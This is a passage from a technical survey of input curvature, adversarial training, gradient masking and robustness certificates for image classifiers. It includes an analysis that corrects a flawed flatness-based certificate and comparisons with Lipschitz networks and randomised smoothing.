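with a sharpness β that each layer learns and the loss penalises. Ordinary softplus would not work here, because its value at zero is (ln 2)/β, which grows without limit as β shrinks. Stacking n of them makes this worse, giving ln(n + 1)/β. The centred version stays at zero, approaches the straight line z/2 as β falls, and approaches ReLU as β grows. Each layer can therefore become almost linear if the data allow it.

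The full method also limits the norms of the convolutional and normalisation layers. Centred softplus alone lowered average normalised curvature from 271 to 57, slightly further than the full method, which lowered it to 69. Limiting the norms of the convolutions takes the most computing time and had no benefit on its own.

The next table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. The gradient and curvature are those of the loss, averaged over test images, and the attack is PGD with l2 perturbations.

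| Training | Gradient norm | Normalised curvature | Clean | Attacked, 0.1 | Attacked, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

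The low-curvature network was hardly more robust than the standard one. With a gradient penalty added, it came within about two points of adversarial training and took 350 seconds per epoch instead of 500. However, the perturbations were small, and the adversarial training used an l2 size of only 0.1.

### Stopping one-step adversarial training from collapsing

Adversarial training is much faster with a single attack step, usually FGSM, but accuracy under multi-step attacks can then drop towards zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports it in a Swin transformer trained on ImageNet. At epoch 57, the network had 52% accuracy under FGSM and 9.8% under 100 steps of PGD.

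The cause is curvature within the single step of a one-step attack, which the attack misses. If training always perturbs images by the same amount, the network can lower the loss at the end of the step and leave it high in between. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi et al., 2026) gives the example of a network trained at a fixed perturbation size such as 8/255. Its FGSM accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255.

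A penalty on nonlinearity discourages such a bump. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed in 2020, rewards gradients at different points of the perturbation set for pointing the same way. ELLE, which Rocamora and coauthors published in 2024, draws two random perturbations η₁ and η₂ and a random fraction a, then penalises the square of

aℓ(x + η₁) + (1 − a)ℓ(x + η₂) − ℓ(x + aη₁ + (1 − a)η₂).

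ELLE penalises the gap between the loss at a point on a line segment and the value linearly interpolated from the losses at the two ends. For a quadratic loss, this gap equals ½a(1 − a)(η₁ − η₂)ᵀH(η₁ − η₂), so ELLE penalises curvature along random directions. Unlike CURE, ELLE needs only loss values, so training does not require differentiating through a gradient. Even so, Teymourian and colleagues found that ELLE used substantially more time or memory than the fastest one-step methods.

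Their own method, SORA, changes the attack rather than the loss. One-step training already computes the gradient before and after the step, and SORA compares the two. If the slope along the step has turned negative, the loss peaked on the way and a shorter step would have reached a higher loss. If the slope has shrunk but is still positive, a longer step would raise the loss further. For a quadratic loss, the best step is the current step divided by 1 − v, where v is the ratio of the slope after the step to the slope before it. SORA uses a moving average of v from earlier batches, so estimating the best step adds almost no computation. For each pixel value, it then draws a random step between zero and the estimated best step.

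The cosine of the angle between the same two gradients also gives a warning. In one training run, it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. For small steps, the drop depends on the component of Hv/‖g‖ perpendicular to the gradient, where v is the attack direction, so it is related to normalised curvature.

On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while two earlier one-step methods collapsed to 1.9%. Without the adaptive step, SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. On CIFAR-10, SORA almost always used its largest allowed step, so the loss was already close enough to linear.

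Changing the attack step can also help. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) bases the step on an lp norm instead of the gradient's sign and reports 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, at 1.42 times the training time of FGSM. The same recipe with an FGSM step collapsed in one of three runs but reached 49.3% in the other two. The new step therefore seems to help mostly by avoiding collapse, although it also raised clean accuracy by about three points. Newer methods like this one may keep one-step training stable with less compute than a curvature penalty.

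### Gradient masking and stronger attacks

A penalty that compares gradients at two points does not constrain the loss between them. Suppose a network's loss gains an extra term A(1 − cos(2πs/h)) along the direction z, where s is the distance from the image. The CURE penalty compares gradients at s = 0 and s = h, where this term has zero slope, so the penalty does not change, but halfway between those points the loss is higher by 2A. An attack that follows the gradient from the image could miss this bump, which would be gradient masking.

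Overconfidence can also make the loss gradient very small. For a two-class problem, the gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With a margin of 20, 1 − p is about two billionths. Both gradients in the CURE penalty could then be almost zero even though the margin changes rapidly with the input.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed how this defeats an ordinary PGD attack. On one CIFAR-10 network, almost every entry of the loss gradient was rounded to zero, so PGD had little gradient to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, made the attack much more effective. They also criticised PGD's fixed step size, which often leaves the attack stuck at a loss well below the maximum.

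Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on differences between scores, which does not depend on the scores' scale. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square, queries the network up to 5,000 times without using gradients. They re-tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack and a version that needs slightly more computation. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10%.

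CURE's original evaluation predates AutoAttack, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for gradient masking in two ways. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also ran SPSA, which estimates the gradient from loss values alone, and accuracy under that attack was 44.5%. If masked gradients had weakened PGD, SPSA should have lowered accuracy further than PGD did. These checks make severe masking unlikely, but all the PGD runs share the weaknesses that Croce and Hein describe.

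Srinivas and colleagues later tested their own CURE network on CIFAR-100 with two attacks from AutoAttack. The first, a self-adjusting PGD that targets specific wrong classes, left CURE with 50.1% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for adversarial training and 22.1% for standard training. The second, Square, was weaker on every network and left CURE with 63.5%. They give no perturbation size, but the accuracies are close to their PGD results at an l2 size of 0.15. CURE's robustness therefore seems real at small l2 distances, and about as far behind adversarial training as the original tests suggested. These results do not show how much of the 41.4% accuracy at 8/255 would remain under the full AutoAttack ensemble.

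Results for a plain gradient penalty suggest how much PGD might overstate robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with such a penalty. At 8/255, its accuracy was 46.7% under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts, but 39.6% under AutoAttack. The accuracy of their adversarially trained network fell almost as much, from 48.9% to 42.1%. PGD overstated the robustness of both networks, so a drop under AutoAttack does not by itself indicate that a penalty has masked the gradients.

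Because the penalty is computed at training points, a low value at the end of training may also be a poor guide to the curvature at new images, which an attacker may target. Srinivas and colleagues found that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger at test images than at training images, even in a network trained with a gradient penalty.

### Does low curvature cause robustness?

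CURE lowers curvature and robustness rises, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues take as evidence that low curvature is the driving effect of adversarial training. The difficulty is that CURE penalises the curvature of the loss, which depends on the slope of the margin as well. For two classes, the Hessian of the cross-entropy is

p(1 − p)∇F∇Fᵀ − (1 − p)∇²F.

The first term has norm p(1 − p)G². It is present even when the margin is linear, and reducing G shrinks it. Srinivas and colleagues use a similar decomposition to explain why a gradient penalty also lowers curvature.

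In one experiment, CURE and the plain gradient penalty ended with the same average gradient norm (8.86) and almost the same accuracy under attack, although CURE had the higher normalised curvature (116 against 89). Much of CURE's robustness in that experiment may therefore have come from smaller gradients.

The low-curvature network better separates the effect of curvature from that of gradient norm. It had about a quarter of the standard network's normalised curvature and a slightly larger gradient norm, but gained only about two points of accuracy at l2 size 0.1, so low curvature alone was clearly not sufficient. Combining the same design with the gradient penalty improved accuracy over the penalty alone by 0.8, 2.3, 3.8 and 4.6 points at sizes 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, even though the gradient norm rose a little. The quadratic model predicts roughly this pattern, because its curvature term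 is proportional to r² and so matters more further from the image. These gains are the best evidence here that curvature has an effect of its own, although the margins may have changed too.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues provide what looks like a counterexample to the idea that networks with lower curvature are more robust. They compared two robust Swin transformers on ImageNet, one trained with a gradient penalty and the other adversarially. The adversarially trained network was more robust, with 56.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 against 51.6%, but it also had higher average normalised curvature.

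The average curvatures were 2.17 and 2.15 over 3,200 images, a difference smaller than the sampling error of about 0.03 in each average. In a second sample of 1,000 images, the order was reversed. The two forms of training are therefore best treated as tied at the clean image. Both greatly reduced curvature compared with the standard network, where it was in the thousands.

The two networks do differ a short distance from the image. Along the direction of a five-step PGD attack, the curvature of the gradient-penalty network rose well above that of the adversarially trained one, and its gradient and loss grew faster. ELLE's measure of nonlinearity, which uses samples from the whole perturbation box, was also more than twice as large for the gradient-penalty network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the gradient penalty may overfit to clean images. Robustness depends on the curvature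 over the whole region an attacker can reach, and a measurement at the image can miss most of it.

*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell et al., 2023) also reports lower curvature in adversarially trained image classifiers than in other classifiers, but it measures a different quantity. Its curvature is the average angle by which the path of a network's internal representations turns from one video frame to the next. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that straightened these paths more tended to have higher accuracy under one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD.

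This kind of curvature can vary independently of the input Hessian. For example, a layer that copies its input has a Hessian of zero but leaves a curved path just as curved. The effect also depends on the task, since adversarial training did not have the same benefit in image segmentation, where a good output has to change from frame to frame. Harrington and colleagues compare existing networks without varying straightness on its own, so their results show that straightness correlates with robustness, but not whether one causes the other.

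### The curvature rate

*The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) proposes a measure that also uses higher derivatives. It takes the norms of a function's first few derivatives with respect to its input, usually up to the fourth, and fits a straight line to their logarithms. The slope is λ. A large λ means that each derivative is much larger than the one before, as happens when a function has fine, rapid variation.

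When λ is computed from only the first two derivatives, it is the logarithm of normalised curvature. Like normalised curvature, it does not change when the function is multiplied by a constant. It therefore does not measure the size of the slope or the margin, and a network with a low λ can still be fragile.

The theory needs repair because the paper gives λ as infinite for the function 1/(1 − x) in one place but elsewhere uses a formula that makes it zero. The printed definition supports the infinite value, because the function's derivatives at zero grow as fast as factorials. The formula would require dividing each derivative by a factorial first.

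λ also depends on the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, the nth derivative shrinks by a factor of 255ⁿ and λ falls by about 5.5. Poschl finds good networks at λ of about 1.5 to 2 on Two Moons, a toy problem with two inputs, and about −3 on MNIST. Poschl attributes the difference to the tasks, but some of it could be due to input scale.

A penalty on the second and third derivatives lowered λ on Two Moons from 1.59 to 0.94, while test error rose only from 32.25% to 32.47%. The error was high because 30% of the training labels were wrong. On MNIST, penalising derivatives made the network's confidence slightly more accurate. Poschl ran no adversarial attack and leaves robustness to future work. For now, normalised curvature measured at several distances from the image is the better-tested choice.

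## Why flatness in the weights does not certify robustness to inputs

Much research studies a different curvature, that of the loss with respect to the network's weights. A network is flat in its weights if small changes to them hardly raise the loss. Flat networks often do better on new data, and Yu and colleagues used this flatness to explain their results on activation functions. Researchers have long suspected that it also protects against adversarial examples. One group published a robustness certificate based on it in 2025, and a counterexample followed in September 2026.

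### Where the two Hessians meet

A two-class classifier with one input x, one weight w and margin wx gives the correct class probability p. The second derivative of its cross-entropy loss is p(1 − p)x² with respect to the weight and p(1 − p)w² with respect to the input.

If w = 100 and x = 0.01, the margin is 1. The curvature in the weight is only 0.00002, but the curvature in the input is about 1,970, and moving the input by 0.01 brings the margin to zero. If w = 1 and x = 1, the margin is again 1, but both curvatures are about 0.2, and the input has to move by 1 to bring the margin to zero. So the first network is far flatter in its weight, yet an attack on it needs an input change only a hundredth as large.

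Multiplying the weight curvature by w² gives 0.2 in both cases, which is also the input curvature times x². This product measures how the loss responds when the input changes by a given fraction of its own size. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, extend the idea to a linear layer of any size. Let h be the vector of features that enters the last layer and W that layer's weight matrix, so the scores are Wh. One can write any change in h as Ah for some matrix A, and

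W(h + Ah) = (W + WA)h.

Perturbing the features therefore has the same effect as perturbing the weights by WA. Petzka and colleagues use this identity to define relative flatness, which combines the weight Hessian of one layer with the inner products of that layer's rows.

The correction for the size of the weights matters because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by ten and dividing the next by ten changes the plain weight Hessian without changing any output. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, similarly rescaled an adversarially trained network. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian changed from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the scaling, with no effect on robustness.

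Petzka and colleagues prove that, at a minimum of the training loss, relative flatness approximates how much the average loss rises under small random changes to the features, provided labels stay constant near each training point in feature space. The same matrix A perturbs every training example, so the perturbations amount to a single weight change WA. The average loss has zero gradient at the minimum, so the first-order term drops out. But an attacker picks a separate perturbation for each image.

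### The certificate of Walter and colleagues

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, apply the identity to adversarial examples. They use a simpler upper bound on relative flatness, which for one example is

κ = ‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²),

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights and pⱼ is the probability of class j. They call κ relative sharpness, because a small value means a flat loss.

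Their certificate limits the rise in the loss, not the fall in the margin. Suppose the network has c classes and m features, inputs have length at most 1, the map from inputs to features has Lipschitz constant L_φ, and every feature vector has length at least b. For a network at a minimum, they state that a perturbation of length r raises the loss by at most

L_φ²κr² / (2b²) + cmL_φ⁶r³ / (24b³).

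The second term accounts for changes in the Hessian. Setting the whole expression equal to a tolerance ε and solving for r gives the radius. The preprint gives a radius that grows with the cube root of ε/κ, but its solution swaps two coefficients. For a small tolerance, the correct solution is close to (b/L_φ)√(2ε/κ).

Walter and colleagues say they do not intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee, and it would be very small for a real network. With ten classes, 512 features, L_φ = 10, b = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound would give even a perfectly flat network a radius of only about 0.0008. Their main conclusion is that flatness gives robustness close to an input but not further away.

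Their experiments support the second half of that conclusion well. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a number s greater than 1 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the network more confident, which shrinks κ. With s = 100, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network under ten steps of PGD at 8/255 rose from 0% to 93%. This gain came entirely from gradient masking. Adversarial examples made for the original network still fooled the scaled one every time, because the two networks make identical predictions.

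Along the path of an attack, κ peaked near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. This follows from the formula, because 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ² approaches zero whenever the network is confident, whether or not it is right. In another test, the loss of an adversarially trained network stayed flat over distances about 20 times larger than for an ordinary one, yet the traces of their weight Hessians were similar (1.0 and 0.6), so the trace did not show which network was more robust.

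In *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) extend relative flatness to convolutional layers and describe the earlier theoretical work as providing certificates for local robustness.

### The missing gradient term

Opazo showed that the certificate is false as stated. The derivation by Walter and colleagues starts with a first-order term, proportional to the gradient of the loss at the example, and then drops it because the network is at a minimum. But at a minimum of the training loss, only the average gradient has to be zero, and the gradients at individual examples can be large and cancel each other.

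Opazo's counterexample has two classes and one feature, the input itself. All three training points are at x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The predictions depend only on the difference β between the two classes' weights. The training loss is lowest when the network gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, at β = ln 2 (about 0.693). At this β, the derivative of each point's loss with respect to β is −1/3 for the points with label 1 and +2/3 for the point with label 0. These derivatives add up to zero, although none of them is zero.

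When a point with label 1 moves from x = 1 to x = 0.99, its loss rises from 0.40547 to 0.40778, an increase of 0.00232. With the weights 0 and ln 2, κ is 0.214 and the certified bound on the increase is 0.000011, which is 210 times too small. The gradient at x = 1 is −0.231, so the omitted term contributes 0.00231, almost the whole increase.

For a loss tolerance of 0.0001, the published expression gives a certified radius of 0.030, but a perturbation of 0.01 changes the loss by 23 times that tolerance. The counterexample refutes the theorem's guarantee, which is about the loss. The predicted class doesn't change, because the network predicts class 1 at every positive x.

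The problem also arises without conflicting labels at one input. With cross-entropy and nonzero features, no finite weights make the gradient at a single example zero. Where the loss has a nonzero gradient in the features, halving a small perturbation along that gradient roughly halves the rise in the loss, while a quadratic bound falls to a quarter. The bound must therefore fail for small enough perturbations. High confidence is of limited help, because for two classes the gradient and the curvature both contain the factor 1 − p and shrink together.

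### One network, many values of κ

Opazo also objects that κ can differ between two sets of weights that give the same probabilities. Adding the same vector to every class's weights adds the same number to every score. This doesn't affect the output of softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, but it changes ‖W‖² and therefore κ.

In the counterexample, adding 10 to both weights raises κ from 0.214 to 95 and cuts the published radius from 0.030 to about 0.0014. The exact relative flatness of Petzka and colleagues does not change under such a shift. Subtracting the average row of W from every row before computing κ keeps κ from changing as well, and gives the smallest value that any such shift can reach.

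The effect is modest in networks as people normally store them. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets, κ was 10% to 12% above its centred value at the start of training and then drifted towards it. But setting one class's weights to zero, a common convention in statistics, doubles κ on average. A certificate that depends on such choices could still be valid, so this objection is less serious than the missing gradient.

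### Opazo's repair

The repaired bound keeps the gradient and replaces κ with a quantity that common shifts do not affect. Let g be the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the features, and D the largest distance between any two rows of W. A feature perturbation of length r then raises the loss by at most

gr + D²r²/8.

The second term comes from a neat fact about softmax. Along a unit direction u in feature space, the second derivative of the loss equals the variance of u·wⱼ, where wⱼ is the row of W for class j and class j has probability pⱼ. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the range here is at most D. The loss therefore has a curvature constant of D²/4 in the features, and the radius for a tolerance ε is the familiar closed form with ε, g and D²/4 in place of F, G and K:

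r = 2ε / (g + √(g² + D²ε/2)).

In the counterexample, this bound is nearly exact.

| | Loss increase at distance 0.01 | Radius for tolerance 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.00232 | 0.00043 |
| Published certificate | 0.000011 | 0.030 |
| Repaired certificate | 0.00232 | 0.00043 |

The repaired radius is a distance between feature vectors. Converting it to a distance between inputs requires dividing by a proven L_φ, which covers every layer except the last. Finding a proven L_φ is the hard part of certifying a deep network, and the repair does not help with it.

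There is also a simpler way to certify that the prediction can't change. The margin F, unlike the loss, is linear in the last layer's features, so the distance in feature space to the nearest point where the margin is zero is exactly F divided by the distance between the two classes' rows of W. Dividing that by L_φ gives a certificate that doesn't require the Hessian.

### The test on trained networks

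Opazo then used the five ResNets and 2,048 test images to check whether the missing term matters in practice. For each of the 10,240 network-image pairs, he moved the feature vector a small fraction of its length in the direction of the loss gradient.

| Step, as a fraction of feature length | Loss rose more than the κ term allows | Median ratio of gradient term to κ term | Median ratio of repaired bound to true increase |
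|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The repaired bound held in every case, but it loosens quickly as the step grows. At a tolerance of 0.1, the radius computed from κ alone was too large for 24% of the pairs. It probably held for the rest because κ overstates the true curvature by enough to make up for the missing gradient.

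These figures leave out the published certificate's cubic term, which can be large in a wide network, so the 24% does not apply to the full expression. The failure at very small steps still applies, because a cubic term shrinks faster than a quadratic one as the step gets smaller. The test also changes only the features, so it doesn't measure robustness to changes in the image.

### Flatness of the loss under attack

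Flatness in the weights does correlate with robustness when the loss is computed on adversarial examples. Stutz and colleagues measured how much this robust loss rose when they perturbed the weights and then attacked the perturbed network again. They scaled each perturbation to the norm of that layer's weights, so that rescaling the network doesn't change the result.

Across many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the average rise in loss under random weight perturbations had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss on test images. The rise under the worst weight perturbation found had a correlation of only 0.54. The table shows some of these networks, with attacks of l-infinity size 8/255.

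| Training | Average rise in robust loss | Error under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 48.9% |
| Adversarial weight perturbations | 0.35 | 54.3% |
| Entropy-SGD, which seeks flat minima | 0.28 | 58.6% |
| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 60.0% |
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 62.8% |

Networks with a low rise tend to have lower error, but the flattest network in the table is not the most robust, and the SiLU network beats plain adversarial training despite being less flat. The measure seems mainly to track robust overfitting, since networks became less flat as they overfitted and early stopping led to flatter ones. Stutz and colleagues add that flatness of the ordinary loss, measured without an attack, cannot be expected to correlate with robustness.

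### Weight curvature and stable explanations

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, May 2026) uses weight curvature to influence input curvature during training. It studies attribution maps, which use the input gradient to show which pixels influenced a prediction. If the gradient changes direction quickly as the input changes, an attacker can alter the map while barely changing the image.

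The argument joins two earlier results. The first is that stochastic gradient descent with a large learning rate can settle only where the weight curvature is low, since it would otherwise overshoot. The second is that small gradients with respect to the weights limit the gradients with respect to the input, because the first layer multiplies the input x by its weights W₁. If v is the gradient of a score with respect to that layer's output W₁x, the score's gradient has norm ‖v‖‖x‖ with respect to W₁ and at most ‖W₁‖‖v‖ with respect to x. The norm of the input gradient is therefore at most ‖W₁‖/‖x‖ times that of the weight gradient.

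This link controls the slopes of the scores, not their second derivatives. Mehrpanah and colleagues approximate the input Hessian of the loss by keeping only the part made of products of slopes. They drop the rest because it vanishes as the network becomes confident, but the part they keep vanishes too. They also assume that the factor linking the two gradients does not become less favourable as the learning rate rises. They state that the result is a trend in expectation, so it guarantees nothing for any single network or input.

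The measured effect is still large. In tests on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the score was how far an attack could change the attribution map, on a scale from 0 to about 2. For a ResNet-50, a larger learning rate lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83%. Training with an explicit penalty on the input gradient gave a score of 0.11 but took about four times as long. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which directly optimises for flat weights, reached only 0.30. The benefit often did not extend to explanations based on a transformer's attention weights, which softmax normalises.

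The score compares only the directions of gradients. A gradient can be large even if its direction hardly changes, and a large gradient makes the prediction easy to change even though its explanation is stable.

### Checking a claimed curvature certificate

Four questions expose most of the problems above.

- Which variables does the Hessian use? If they are weights, the claim needs an argument that converts input perturbations into weight perturbations, and a proven bound on every layer in between.
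- Which function does the certificate bound? A bound on the margin settles whether the prediction can change. A bound on the loss does so only if the tolerance keeps the correct class's probability above one half, and a bound on the average loss says nothing about a single input.
- Does the bound keep the gradient term? A proof may drop it only if the gradient is zero at the input it certifies. A zero average over the training set is not enough.
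- Does the value survive a rewriting of the same network? Two easy tests are to add one vector to every row of the last layer, and to multiply one ReLU layer by ten while dividing the next by ten. A value that changes is not a measure of the network's robustness, though it may still give a valid certificate.

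## When to use a curvature certificate instead of another method

Someone who wants a proof of robustness can usually choose between a curvature certificate, a 1-Lipschitz network, randomised smoothing and linear bound propagation. Linear bound propagation methods, such as CROWN, bound each neuron's output above and below by linear functions.

### Guarantee, norm and cost

| Method | Guarantee | Norms | Networks covered | Work per image |
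|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature, closed form | Deterministic | Any lp, best in l2 | Smooth activations | One gradient per rival class |
| Curvature, convex search | Deterministic | l2 | Smooth activations | Up to 600 gradients per rival class |
| 1-Lipschitz network | Deterministic | Usually l2 | Purpose-built layers | One forward pass |
| Linear bound propagation | Deterministic | l1, l2 and l-infinity | Most activations, including ReLU | New bounds for every neuron |
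| Randomised smoothing | High probability | Mainly l2 | Any classifier | Thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes |

Only smoothing can issue a wrong certificate by chance. *LipNeXt* puts the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and argues that even this is too high for security-critical uses. Lowering the rate requires a larger number of noisy copies of each image, and sampling is already so slow that most evaluations cover at most 1,000 test images. The certificate also applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original network, so the deployed classifier has to sample noise for every prediction.

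Rounding can undermine the deterministic guarantees too. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about the largest 1-Lipschitz networks, which are trained in reduced precision. Whether their layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1 depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline.

### Curvature against linear bounds on the same network

Singla and Feizi computed average certificates with both CROWN and their curvature method on the same MNIST networks with sigmoid activations.

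| Layers | Curvature penalty | CROWN | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0.284 | 0.485 |
| 3 | None | 0.246 | 0.069 |
| 4 | None | 0.195 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.398 | 1.078 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.406 | 1.053 |

For networks trained without the curvature penalty, the curvature certificate gives a larger radius than CROWN at two layers, but CROWN's radius is 3.6 times larger at three layers and about 43 times larger at four. For networks trained with the penalty, the curvature radius is about 2.6 times CROWN's at every depth. The penalty gives the curvature certificate an advantage in this comparison, because it directly lowers the bound that the certificate uses.

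For an existing network with more than two layers, linear bound propagation is the safer choice. Curvature certificates become competitive when the user can retrain the network.

### Current records for 1-Lipschitz networks

In *LipNeXt*'s comparisons, its networks have the highest certified accuracy at almost every l2 radius. The table shows results for its largest networks in each setting. Training for the second row also used images from a diffusion model, and the ImageNet rows show results for two separately trained networks.

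| Dataset | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | |
| CIFAR-10, generated images added | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | | | |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 41.0% | | | | 22.4% |

The exception is radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10 without generated images, where AOL, an older design, has a certified accuracy of 49.0% and a clean accuracy of 71.6%. The lead on ImageNet is narrower than the difference in size suggests. BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz network with 86 million parameters, reached a certified accuracy of 40.7% at radius 36/255 when trained with generated images.

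These are records for Lipschitz methods, but smoothing can certify far more of ImageNet. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and coauthors certified 71% of ImageNet images at an l2 radius of 0.5 by using a diffusion model to remove the added noise before classifying. Smoothing is the stronger option for large photographs if the user can accept a small chance of error and the time sampling takes.

The best curvature-trained network on CIFAR-10 certified 52.1% at 36/255, 21 points below the first row of the table. Much of this gap probably comes from network size and training recipe. In the experiments of Entesari and colleagues, an SLL network without a curvature penalty certified 45.0% at that radius, and adding the penalty raised this by 1.6 points. *LipNeXt* lists an SLL network with 236 million parameters at 64.8%. For now, a larger network and a better recipe seem to help much more than the penalty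 does.

### Why curvature adds little to these networks

One might hope to compute a curvature certificate for a record-holding network and keep whichever radius is larger. This fails for two reasons.

The networks in *LipNeXt* use an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. The absolute value has a kink at zero, so the network has no finite K.

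Even with a smooth replacement, the break-even curvature should still be close to zero, because the local slope G should stay close to L almost everywhere. The layers combine length-preserving orthogonal matrices with shifts and absolute values, and away from the kinks, none of these operations shrinks a small change in its input.

Lipschitz and curvature certificates therefore work best with opposite designs. The ideal Lipschitz classifier described by Brau and colleagues has a gradient of norm exactly 1, so its margin equals the distance to the boundary and the certificate is exact. A curvature certificate works best when the margin is nearly flat around the data and steepens gradually towards the boundary. Smooth activations tend to produce this second shape because, for example, a stack of tanh layers shrinks most changes in its input.

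### Smoothing bounds curvature whatever the network

Randomised smoothing gives any classifier a finite K. Let f be the classifier's output for one class, with values between 0 and 1. Let p(x) be the average of f(x + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The gradient of this average is

∇p(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²,

where E is the expectation over the noise. The formula contains no derivative of f, because one can differentiate the noise distribution instead. Doing this twice gives the curvature in any unit direction v:

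vᵀ∇²p(x)v = E[(u² − 1) f(x + ε)] / σ², with u = vᵀε/σ.

Here u follows a standard normal distribution. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the expectation is largest when f is 1 wherever |u| exceeds 1 and 0 elsewhere. This choice gives 2φ(1), or about 0.484, where φ is the standard normal density. The opposite choice gives the minimum, about −0.484. Every eigenvalue of the Hessian of p therefore has absolute value at most 0.484/σ².

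This K does not depend on the weights, depth or activation function. It is 7.7 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5, even if f comes from a deep ReLU network or returns only a class label. Singla and Feizi also proved that smoothing bounds curvature.

The usual smoothing certificate relies on a Lipschitz bound instead of this fact. The function Φ⁻¹(p(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. The class keeps its majority as long as p stays above one half, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p(x)). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

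### What the gradient adds to a smoothing certificate

Two groups worked out in 2020 how much larger the radius becomes if one also knows the gradient of p. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, proved a certificate that takes the value p and the gradient norm G at the input. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, arrived at the same l2 certificate independently. One solves three equations for w₁, w₂ and the radius r:

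Φ(w₁) − Φ(w₂) = p

φ(w₁) − φ(w₂) = σG

Φ(w₁ − r/σ) − Φ(w₂ − r/σ) = ½

The equations describe the worst classifier that fits the two measurements. It returns the correct class only inside a slab between two parallel planes, which are perpendicular to the gradient and lie on either side of x. The slab contains a share p of the noise, and x is closer to one plane by just enough to produce the gradient G. The radius is how far x must move towards the nearer plane before that share falls to one half.

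For a given p, the gradient norm cannot exceed φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. When it reaches this bound, the farther plane is infinitely far away and the certificate equals the usual one. The next table shows the results for p = 0.8 and σ = 1. The last column is the closed-form curvature radius applied to p − ½ with K = 0.484.

| Gradient norm, as a share of its maximum | Usual radius | Second-order radius | Closed-form curvature radius |
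|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| 0% | 0.84 | 1.27 | 1.11 |

The second-order radius is always at least as large as the closed-form one because it uses everything that Gaussian averaging implies about p, while the closed form uses only the largest possible curvature.

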